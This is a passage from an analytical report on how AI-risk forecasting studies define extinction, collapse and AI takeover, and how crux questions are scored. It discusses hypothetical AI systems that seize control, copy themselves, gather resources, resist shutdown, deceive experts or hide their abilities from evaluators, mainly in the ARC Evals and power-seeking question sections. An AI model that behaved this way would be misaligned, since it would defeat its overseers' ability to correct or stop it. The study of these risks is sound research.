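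The collapse condition also loosens the 2100 deadline, because the collapse only has to begin before then. Blake seems to have overlooked this on the call, saying that a virus that killed 99.9% of people and left a few alive for another 20 years "wouldn't even come close to resolving the question". If the virus struck in 2095, about eight million people would survive at first and would produce far less than $1 trillion a year, and after they died nobody would produce anything. The question would resolve yes under the written rules, provided that the panel blamed AI.

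Participant 18, a sceptic, raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing the same feature. They had focused on the "million years" and missed that a collapse would count if it made extinction nearly certain, even in 2120 or 2220. Warnings from people who had helped develop the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also contributed to the increase.

Later, while preparing for a call, the same participant looked more closely at the GDP figure and concluded that it implied the death of at least 85% of the population and the near-total economic disempowerment of the rest. The participant lowered the forecast to 0.2%, partly for that reason and partly because they had come to think military AI might reduce some risks. The 85% estimate is sensible, since a GDP of $1 trillion would support about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the present population, at $2.15 a day, the World Bank's extreme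 poverty line at the time.

Others argued as if the collapse condition did not exist. When the organisers asked for the sceptics' best arguments, Wesley wrote that killing every last person is very hard and that "if a few survived that wouldn't trigger the resolution criteria", which is true only if the survivors eventually recover. The sceptic James wrote that "extinction or near-extinction" was really hard, which is closer to the rules but still leaves out the case of a billion people living in permanent poverty. Some of the forecasts therefore probably estimate the chance of extinction alone, although the definition also included collapse.

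### What counts as caused by AI

Under the panel's test, which lawyers call "but for", AI caused a catastrophe if the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. Blake thought this wording was critical when answering a companion question about AI causing the deaths of at least 60% of humanity within five years. Blake wrote that a terrorist using AI to make a new virus would probably count, as would a nuclear war that followed from AI shifting the balance of power. Given how widely people will be using AI by 2100, Blake found it hard to imagine any disaster on that scale, "short of an asteroid hit", without a major AI component. Blake put the companion question at 1.5%, roughly ten times the forecast for the main one. Much of that difference comes from the lower death toll it requires, so we can't tell from these forecasts how much the causal wording contributed.

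The main question uses the same test, so Blake's point applies there too. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 1% chance and extinction from AI a 0.38% chance. Someone who held those views and then adopted Blake's reading would have to count most of the 1% as extinction from AI. Their AI forecast would more than double, even though they expected the same events as before.

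In a clarification to another question that used the test, the organisers said that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without the technology. A terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon than they could otherwise have had would count. The 80% rule also limits the test, because neither the researchers who work on long-run risks nor those who work on global health could produce a yes alone. Each group is half the panel, so even if everyone in one group says yes, more than 60% of the other must agree.

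The panel consists of people who worked at Open Philanthropy in 2023. If humanity goes extinct there will be no panel, and in most other cases its members will be long dead. So forecasters have to guess what those people would have believed about a world without 70 years of AI development. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves found that sceptics had little trust in questions decided by people who seemed to belong to the other side, which Open Philanthropy had helped to recruit.

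### Humans, descendants and digital people

The definition of a human allows for large changes in biology and reproduction. A child with heavily edited genes would count through the chain of live births. Someone grown in an artificial womb might fail that test but could still qualify by being able to have children with the people of 2022. The biology professors are also from 2022, so a later generation cannot redefine humanity to include its machines.

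A digital copy of a person fails all three tests, so without the last clause, a future in which everyone willingly became digital would count as extinction. The exemption depends on the words "all" and "choose". If everyone became digital except for 500,000 people who refused, the biological population would be below one million and might stay there. Read literally, the rules would count this as an unrecoverable collapse, even though they would not if those 500,000 had also agreed. The panel would presumably rule otherwise, but forecasters have to guess how it would rule. The panel would also have to decide whether people chose to become digital if AI systems had left them no other way to earn a living.

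Some sceptics expected that AI and humans might evolve together and gradually merge. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that this outcome would not fit their resolution criteria cleanly. Neither clause appears in the published reasons for revising forecasts, so there is no sign that the definition of humanity changed any number. That definition was also the part of the wording least relevant to the two groups' disagreement.

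### How far the wording moved the numbers

Sixteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts on the main question. The table shows the six whose explanations involved the wording (1, 16 and 18) or who most affected the published results.

| Participant | Group | Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concerned | 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking over without human extinction |
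| 2 | Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public concern, which made a slowdown likelier |
| 6 | Concerned | 25% | 20% | People taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 16 | Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | A far lower answer to Carlsmith's series of questions |
| 17 | Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | Uncertainty about how AI will develop and where people will use it |
| 18 | Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | A closer reading of the collapse condition, among other things |

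Participant 1's revision is the clearest case of a definition changing a forecast. After the forum discussions, this participant put a 10% chance on an AI takeover that does not kill everyone. For example, the AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might preserve humans in order to trade with distant aliens who care about them. The participant assumed the question excluded such outcomes, and their 10% chance matches the fall in the forecast from 65% to 55%. The participant's overall worry about AI was about the same as before.

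Participant 16 also worked through Carlsmith's questions and arrived at roughly 0.002%, about a hundredth of the figure for the main question. The participant thought the two had the same intent despite their different wording. But Carlsmith's final event is broader in one way, because humanity can lose control without anyone dying, and narrower in others, because it has to happen by 2070 and through misaligned power-seeking.

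These differences don't obviously add up to a factor of 100, and Participant 16 explained the gap differently. The participant said the main forecast was too high because the date was so distant and because they disliked forecasting 0%. They then halved that forecast, which left it about 50 times the product of the chain. Critics of multiplied premises would say the chain's product was the biased number. One person produced both numbers within a few weeks, which is at least a reason to be wary of treating either as the forecaster's real opinion.

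Two other sceptics show how weakly people are committed to exact figures when probabilities are this small. Participant 21 raised their forecast a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, after arguing at length about how many zeros to use. Participant 22 said that a typing error had turned one in a million into one in ten million, but the published table lists the mistaken figure as one in a billion.

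With eleven people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so it can depend on one person. The concerned group's final median of 20% is Participant 6's forecast, which fell because that participant thought people were taking AI risk more seriously. Participant 1's higher forecast fell by ten points without affecting the median.

The sceptics' median was more sensitive to wording. If Participant 18 had not raised their forecast, the median would have stayed at 0.10%, and if Participant 16 had not lowered theirs, it would have risen to 0.20%. The published median rose to 0.12% because both changed their forecasts, one after rereading the collapse condition and the other after comparing two versions of the question.

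### Two futures under each definition

Two imaginary futures show what the definitions would make of the same events. Both happen in 2060, before every deadline.

In the first scenario, AI systems with faulty objectives seize permanent control of governments, armies and companies against their developers' wishes. They kill almost nobody, and most people live comfortably. In the second, a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen that it could not have made otherwise. The disease kills 70% of humanity within a year, and about three billion survivors rebuild.

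| Definition | Comfortable takeover | Engineered plague |
|---|---|---|
| XPT catastrophe: AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | No | Unclear |
| XPT extinction: AI reduces the population below 5,000 | No | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, main question | Unclear | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, companion question: AI causes at least 60% of humans to die within five years | No | Yes |
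| Carlsmith's premise 4: misaligned power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage | Unclear | No |
| Carlsmith's premise 5: it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Yes | No |
| Carlsmith's premise 6: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Unclear | No |

The plague doesn't satisfy any of Carlsmith's premises because people caused it. His conclusion, as given in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, concerns "misaligned, power-seeking AI systems", whereas the terrorists' model did what they asked. The plague also doesn't count under the main question of the adversarial collaboration, because too many people survive and they recover too soon. Whether it counts under the XPT depends on whether AI is considered to have killed people when terrorists used it to do so. Some teams had biological weapons in mind when they answered, but others may not have counted a disease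 that people released.

It is unclear whether the takeover would satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise, because a peaceful seizure of the world economy might do no damage or might count as the largest theft in history. Whether it would satisfy his sixth is also unclear, because he considers that largely a question of ethics.

The main question is unclear for a more technical reason. Its wording does not settle whether world GDP includes the output of AI systems outside human control. If that output counts, the world economy is enormous and has not collapsed. If it doesn't, the part of the economy that humans still control could be worth less than $1 trillion a year, and a world of comfortable, well-fed people would qualify as an unrecoverable collapse.

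The organisers did settle this point for a different question in the same study, on whether world output would jump by more than 15% in a year by 2070, by excluding "production by AI not under the control of humans". Because of this exclusion, Stella, a concerned participant, reasoned that such growth could happen only if people had learned to control very powerful AI. She therefore gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance if the growth occurred and 19.8% if it did not. If forecasters had applied the same exclusion to the main question, Participant 1 might have had no reason to cut 65% to 55%, since at least some takeovers without extinction would have counted.

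### The objection that takeover was left out

Few readers seem to have expected the GDP condition to cover a takeover, and the more common reading was that the study had left takeovers out. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. His probabilities otherwise resembled the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. At that ratio, someone who gives extremely bad outcomes a 40% chance gives extinction 8%. The study would have recorded that person as less worried than the organisers expected anyone in the concerned group to be.

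Josh Rosenberg, the first author, replied that the organisers had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's. They had interviewed experts but found no satisfactory resolution criteria for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential or for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered. Rosenberg thought the forecasts supported this, since the definition seemed to capture much of the risk that the concerned participants saw.

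The first half of the reply is convincing, because checking that a dystopia is beyond recovery is as hard as checking that a loss of control is permanent. The second half is weaker, although Participant 1's numbers support it, since 55 of the original 65 points stayed inside the definition. The organisers had looked for people likely to give a high probability to existential catastrophe, so someone who mainly feared a takeover without mass death would have been less likely to be selected, and the definition would naturally seem adequate to those who were.

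The study also included a survey question that comes closer to describing takeover. Participants were asked by what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The same commenter doubted that the answers meant much. He asked whether the statement would be true if humans deferred to AI advisers that served their interests, slowly enhanced themselves until they were artificial, or carefully chose AI successors to manage their resources. A forecaster could expect AI to become the primary force and welcome it, and some participants said they would not necessarily regard this as a bad outcome.

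He suggested asking instead when the gap in ability between AI and present-day humans will match the gap between humans and field mice, or when a civilisation that wants vast amounts of energy will harness more than 1% of the sun's yearly output. These questions avoid the trouble about advisers and successors only because they measure how powerful AI is and leave out who controls it, so a world of perfectly obedient machines could meet both conditions.

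To define takeover itself, the commenter proposed that AI systems are in control if they could easily kill or torture humans should they want to. Rosenberg thought this was going in a helpful direction, and that the main thing to define was AI control of resources and power. But the proposal tests ability, so a trusted AI government that humanity had deliberately put in charge would also meet it. The commenter agreed that control was the main thing and added the condition that either nobody had meant these AI systems to be successors, or the people who appointed them would later think that better-aligned systems, or keeping control themselves, would have been much better. He regretted that the wording had to be so complicated. A resolver would have to establish what powerful AI systems could do if they wanted to and, if people had handed over control, whether they would regret it, possibly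 after those systems had spent years influencing their opinions.

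## Can power-seeking and misalignment be turned into observable events?

If a resolver cannot easily tell whether AI systems have taken control, it may be easier to look for earlier events, such as a model resisting shutdown. The participants in the adversarial collaboration spent much of their eight weeks looking for cruxes of this kind. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas.

Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the most promising ideas into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these 33 "flash" questions and about an hour on each of four others. All but one of the 37 resolve by 2030.

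For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The organisers worked out the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two branches have to average out to the forecaster's overall figure. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then:

P(U | no C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Of 647 sets of answers, they dropped 13 that were impossible or highly implausible, for example because the formula gave a negative probability.

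These conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Someone may estimate a higher risk if the US government regulates AI because they think regulation is harmful, or because they think governments regulate only when AI has become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants reasoned in the second way, treating an event as evidence about the risk rather than a cause of it.

### Value of information

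Value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to improve their forecast on another. The evidence ratio that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares the two branches of a question but ignores how likely each branch is. The new measure takes this into account:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(no C) × D[P(U | no C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

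D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, D is how much her expected score rises when she reports p instead of q, assuming p is correct. The study's figures use base-10 logarithms.

Suppose Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux a 35% chance. If the crux happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The divergence between 28% and 20% is about 0.0080, and between 15.7% and 20% it is about 0.0027. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

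To interpret that number, we need to compare it with the most Alice could learn. If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be −0.2 × log(0.2) − 0.8 × log(0.8), or about 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum. Scores should be expressed as a share of the maximum when comparing the groups, because the maximum is only 0.0034 for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% but 0.244 for a concerned participant who puts it at 25%.

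Sceptics also cannot consistently think that a large increase in their forecast is likely. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at each participant's own best question and found that the median was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. For a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%, a question would be worth about 5.3% if it were about an event with a 20% chance of happening, and the forecast would fall to 6% if the event happened and rise to 30% if it didn't.

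### Value of discrimination

A question can inform two people without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much the answer is expected to shrink their disagreement. If a and b are two people's probabilities of a catastrophe, then:

VOD = G[a, b] − {c × G[a if C, b if C] + (1 − c) × G[a if no C, b if no C]}

G[a, b] = D[a, b] + D[b, a]

G measures two people's disagreement as what each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. The weight c is a compromise between their probabilities for the crux, based on the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they expect to disagree less once they know the answer to the crux, and a negative result means they expect to disagree more. The organisers calculated this result for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

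### "ARC Evals" and the ability to escape

ARC Evals, now called METR, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question with its name was the one that most often brought pairs together. It resolves yes if, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a project with similar objectives concludes that state-of-the-art models can do three things:

1. make effective plans for copying themselves without human help
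2. acquire the resources they need
3. resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment

For a yes, evaluators must show that the AI has these abilities, either in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them, and they decide for themselves what counts as "effective". The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

The sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael were the median pair on this question, ranked by the share of their disagreement that the answer would remove.

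| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22.2%. They currently disagree by 0.493 on the G measure, and would disagree by 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The value of discrimination is 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401), or about 0.026, about 5% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues applied this percentage to the gap and reported that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7.

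Even this small convergence depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely a yes is. If a yes has Yael's 31.5% probability, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she cannot consistently expect her own forecast to fall. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. The more likely answer is no, which would hardly change Blake's forecast. Their forecasts would move closer mainly because Yael would have seen several years pass without the dangerous abilities she feared.

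The tag on the short version of the question, "Evidence of misalignment", describes it poorly. All three conditions concern what a system is able to do, whereas misalignment concerns what it is disposed to do. A model could pass every test when evaluators tell it to copy itself, and never try to do so otherwise. A misaligned model might also hide its abilities from the evaluators.

James, a sceptic, made this objection in detail. He pointed out that the models might only barely meet the conditions, and would not have to do any of these things in the wild, harm anyone, or be able to improve themselves. He also expected people to work harder on alignment and safeguards if the question resolved yes. Blake thought the question was mostly about whether evaluators could pressure a model into behaviour they would call a warning sign, and would have given a far lower forecast if a model had to do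 these things unprompted. Another sceptic, Eve, thought safety organisations had powerful incentives to conclude that the conditions had technically been met.

Ume, a concerned participant, concluded from the same wording that a yes to "Evidence of misalignment" would be strong evidence of alignment. Ume gave a yes a 6% chance and said it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 3%. A misaligned system with the required abilities would have little reason to show them, unless it was clever enough to pass the tests but foolish enough to reveal itself before it could win. Most of the 6% therefore came from worlds where an aligned system demonstrates its abilities honestly.

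The third condition is also vague about how hard the task must be. A reader of the study asked whether it would be enough for a model to keep spare copies running with several cloud companies, or whether it would have to break into secured private computing clusters and run there, which would be much harder. Zoe, a concerned participant with a low forecast, doubted that copies could stay hidden even on ordinary cloud services, because these keep detailed logs.

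A moderator suggested to Blake a question that comes closer to testing disposition, asking whether an AI system given a harmless task, such as making a dinner reservation, would try to copy itself on a vast scale, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Blake called this somewhat useful but did not expect a yes to change the forecast much, because Blake already considered some risk of this kind plausible and a limited incident might even reduce the danger by alarming people. The organisers did not include this question among the 37.

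### "Power-seeking shutdown" and the response of developers

Another question did require a system to misbehave. It resolves yes if, by 2030, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it has done at least one of the following:

- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken control of a bank account or crypto wallet
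- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to spread itself or to get around its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it
- hacked or carried out a cyberattack

The system has to do these things "autonomously", and the developers may act by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 30%, and the sceptics' was 5%. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the question resolved yes and 17.8% if it resolved no.

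The list is the study's most direct attempt to turn power-seeking into observable events, since investigators could document every item. However, it omits the cause that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, which is a problem with the system's objectives. The word "autonomously" doesn't imply such a problem, because a software agent that opens a crypto wallet to pay suppliers, as its owner wanted, might meet the description without being misaligned.

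The shutdown condition also makes the answer depend on how people respond. If a model hacks a server and its developer fixes the fault and keeps selling the model, the question stays open. A careless industry could therefore produce fewer yes resolutions than a careful one. The wording doesn't require the behaviour to have caused the shutdown, only to have come before it. Companies regularly retire old models, so a literal resolver could count a routine retirement if the model had misbehaved in a test a year earlier.

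A separate question, "Power-seeking", shows that a question's label can differ from what it tests. It required a significant example of power-seeking behaviour from a large state-of-the-art model, but defined this as a demonstrated capability for sustained deception of human experts. A model that deceived experts in a study because the researchers told it to would qualify. The concerned group's median risk was lower after a yes (18%) than after a no (21.3%), which is surprising given the question's name.

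### "IC demonstration" and what counts as a demonstration

Instrumental convergence (IC) is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help achieve almost any goal. Both groups regarded it as important to the risk from AI. The question was whether by 2030 there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models, in different domains, independently demonstrating such subgoals.

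The concerned group's median forecast was 65% and the sceptics' was 14%, yet the median value of information was zero in both groups. Ume thought the effect was not very difficult to demonstrate and so would not update much. Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it. Gus expected more such papers and thought they would lead people not to trust AI to act on its own.

Wesley, from the concerned group, asked who would judge what counted as a demonstration. His probabilities depended so much on the answer that he called his forecast "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast". The criteria specify a date, a number and a type of document, but peer reviewers decide whether a paper is worth publishing, and they don't have to agree on what it means for a program to have a subgoal. A resolver with four papers about small simulated agents would still have to decide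 whether they counted as demonstrations, which the criteria were supposed to settle.

Another question tested the same idea with a poll of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists instead of the papers. It required at least 40% to agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. This question was also worth nothing to the median participant in either group.

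Only one of the 37 questions had a larger gap between the groups' medians than "IC demonstration" did. That question was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. The medians were 80% and 10%, and it too had a median value of zero in both groups. Two people can disagree strongly about what will happen by 2030 even if that isn't why they disagree about 2100.

### "Transformative growth" and output under human control

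The one question with a later deadline was whether, by 2070, world output in some year will be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a slump counts only if it passes that threshold. The resolver would normally use World Bank data. If humans go extinct, the rules tell the resolver to imagine one surviving worker who produces a single good each year.

The concerned group's median forecast was 43%, and the sceptical group's was 2%. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, since the lowest concerned forecast was 15% and the highest sceptical one was 11.2%.

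This question has by far the best data source of the four, but participants disagreed on whether a yes would be good or bad news. Of the 22, ten would raise their forecast of catastrophe after a yes, eight would lower it and four would not change it. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lowering it.

Stella gave 1% after a yes and 19.8% after a no because, as mentioned earlier, output by AI outside human control is excluded. She thought a catastrophe after a yes would require a contrived series of events. People would first have to build AI able to produce such growth and keep it under control, and then a later, more powerful system would have to escape. The methods that controlled the earlier systems would have to fail on the later one, and the earlier systems would have to be unable to help devise better methods.

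Vincent, also concerned, gave 60% after a yes and 13.9% after a no. He thought economically useful AI and AI that could end the world have a lot in common. He also expected companies to take a long time to deploy new systems, so growth might stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous. He doesn't mention the exclusion in his explanation, and he may have been forecasting any growth driven by AI, whoever controlled it.

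Stella's overall forecast is about 10% and Vincent's is about 30%. The 20-point gap would widen to 59 points if the growth happened and shrink to six if it didn't, in which case Stella would be more worried than Vincent.

Their colleague Xander agreed with Stella about the direction, but for a different reason. He thought a year of such growth would almost certainly mean that superhuman AI had existed without killing everyone that year.

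This question was worth 8.9% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, more than any other question, but only 0.02% to the median sceptic. For the median pair, it was expected to widen the disagreement by 5.3%.

### Different events behind the same yes

Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, suggested that some of these disagreements may be an artefact of the method. A question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" can resolve yes in many ways. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't will imagine an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Their forecasts of what follows a yes will differ, even if they would react identically to any particular event.

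Suppose two forecasters agree that an alarming incident would mean a 20% risk of catastrophe and a trivial one a 1% risk. The first thinks that if the question resolves yes, there is an 80% chance the incident was alarming, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance. Their forecasts after a yes will be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2% and 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. This gap of 13 points will disappear once they learn which kind of incident it was.

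The answers to "ARC Evals" fit this description. James pictured models that barely pass, and Ume pictured a well-behaved system showing what it can do. Kim, a sceptic, pictured a self-spreading "AGI virus" and would raise their risk estimate from 0.02% to 5%. Kim added that this depended on whether the result was real or just a threshold in some researchers' toy model.

If Lawsen is right, the value of discrimination may understate how much the groups would converge, because the formula uses what people say they would believe knowing only that the question resolved yes, not what they would conclude from the details. The two imaginary forecasters still differ greatly about which incidents are likely, and that disagreement may be what they most need to argue about. Rosenberg and colleagues accept the problem and think better wording could reduce but not eliminate it. For instance, one could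 split "ARC Evals" into a question about a laboratory test and another about a model that escapes unprompted, but each would still cover a range of events, and the second would be much less likely to resolve yes by 2030.

### Judges that each side trusts

Some of the 37 questions relied on what trusted people will think instead of describing events. The table compares four of these with the four questions above. It gives information as a percentage of the maximum for the median participant, and its last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

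| Question | What decides it | Information, concerned | Information, sceptics | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Evaluators' findings | 1.35% | 0.90% | −5.35% |
| Power-seeking shutdown | Developers' actions after misbehaviour | 0.38% | 0.04% | −2.01% |
| IC demonstration | Peer-reviewed papers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative growth | World Bank data | 8.93% | 0.02% | +5.34% |
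| Alignment researchers changing minds | Statements by five named researchers | 2.43% | 0% | +10.33% |
| Alignment solution | A panel that the concerned group chooses | 1.51% | 0.01% | +1.95% |
| Supers changing minds | A new survey of XPT superforecasters | 0.43% | 1.15% | −0.57% |
| Progress in lethal technologies | A panel of 20 top superforecasters | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about the opinions of people like themselves. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will say that their probability of an AI catastrophe has halved. A yes would lower that group's median forecast to 6%. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster will put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030.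 A yes would raise the sceptics' median forecast to 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think participants planned to copy the researchers whose judgement they trust. If those researchers have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would also convince the participants. This reasoning doesn't work for researchers on the other side of the debate, as Gus explained. The alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so he was not sure he should update just because they changed their minds later.

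Riley and Claire's forecasts show the result. Riley, who is concerned, gave a catastrophe a 30% chance, which would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, gave it 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the gap should grow from 30 points to about 34.

The "Alignment solution" question had the same effect. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there will be a theoretical solution that most people who have thought carefully about the problem believe should work. If there were one, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change.

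Surveying named people is an easy way to resolve a question, and experts can take account of evidence that no question writer foresaw. But a forecaster who says "I will worry when people like me worry" has not said what would worry them, so a government could not use the answer to decide what to monitor. The method also assumes, as the XPT's reciprocal scoring does, that the chosen group judges well, and here the two sides disagreed about which group that was.

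Event questions differ only in degree. In "ARC Evals", evaluators decide what counts as "effective", and researchers at Open Philanthropy decide which other projects are similar enough to count. Eve distrusts safety organisations in the same way that Gus distrusted the researchers. Event questions also don't guarantee convergence, as "Transformative growth" shows.

With eleven people in each group, most of the rankings are unreliable. The organisers tested them by repeatedly drawing new samples of eleven from the participants' answers. In the concerned group, "Transformative growth" ranked above almost every other question in every sample. Among the sceptics, "Supers changing minds" ranked above each other question in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely noise.

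### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

The participants in the adversarial collaboration had to invent cruxes while arguing about them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower method that the same institute tried between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would greatly change this estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

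The researchers wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how it would change their forecast of extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the 75 questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two existing platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

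| From the interviews | Share of maximum information | From the platforms | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | "Superalignment" succeeds | 0.28% |
| "Administrative disempowerment" by AI | 3.55% | A bet on the Turing test between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
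| Developers disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Human–machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

The platform questions were popular, but nobody had chosen them for their bearing on extinction. People may simply be curious about when a machine will pass Aguirre's parity exam. The comparison therefore shows that popularity is a poor guide to relevance, but it is weaker evidence on whether interviews are better than other deliberate ways of finding relevant questions. The scores are also averages over only eight people, most of whom thought extinction by AI was unlikely, so one person's strong reaction could raise a question's score considerably.

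The method is also labor-intensive, as producing the list took more than 20 interviews and weeks of drafting. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, one or two questions per interviewee, and using language models to help with the writing.

The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether anyone had aligned AI successfully. Both groups valued the question about "administrative disempowerment", which is an unusual attempt to give loss of control a measurable form. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any one of these things:

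- freeze assets that affect at least 1% of the population, or 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict access to certain housing or jobs for more than 5% of citizens for at least a year

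Election authorities, courts and banks keep records of such things, so a resolver could check them far more easily than Carlsmith's "disempowerment". But the published summary doesn't require the AI to act against anyone's wishes. A government that uses software to confine a minority to one region would satisfy it, even though humans would still be in charge.

The power-seeking question in the table lists similar behaviours to "Power-seeking shutdown", but has a lower cost threshold of $5 million and a deadline twenty years later, in 2050. Its score of 1.59% looks far better than the 0.04% that the earlier version had for the median sceptic. The later deadline may explain some of the difference, but the 1.59% is a mean and the 0.04% a median, and a few people with large updates can pull a mean far above the typical answer.

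For misalignment, the experts valued a question labeled "No aligned AGI". It resolves yes if by 2070 no system meets all three of these conditions: it has the abilities of an AGI, it does well on the best available alignment tests, and experts say in surveys that it is aligned. The test and survey results are observable, but the resolution again depends on expert opinion. The question would also resolve yes if nobody had built an AGI, although its label suggests a dangerous machine that nobody has managed to align.

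## Did sharper definitions narrow the spread of forecasts?

The XPT gave its participants about three pages of definitions, but their forecasts still varied widely. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. This suggests that vague wording did not cause much of the disagreement about AI risk.

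Precise wording doesn't guarantee agreement. It may still have reduced disagreement, but nobody knows how far apart the same people would have been on a looser question.

### Four reasons for two forecasts to differ

If one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance and another gives it 1%, they may understand the term differently. A researcher could check by describing particular events and asking both whether each one counts. The researcher could also ask the same person to forecast under both readings, as a superforecaster in Good Judgment's review did for two definitions of "strategic awareness".

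Forecasters may also agree that AI will probably do great harm but disagree about whether that harm will meet the question's definition of catastrophe. If so, their forecasts should move closer together when the question covers a wider range of outcomes.

The answer format can also affect forecasts. Someone asked for a percentage may write 1% for an event she thinks very unlikely, but might have written "one in a million" if asked for odds. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning people to one format or the other for the same event.

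Another possible explanation is that the two forecasters expect different things to happen. This real disagreement is what remains once the other three explanations are ruled out. Nearer-term questions can also expose it, if both people forecast the same event and one turns out to be wrong.

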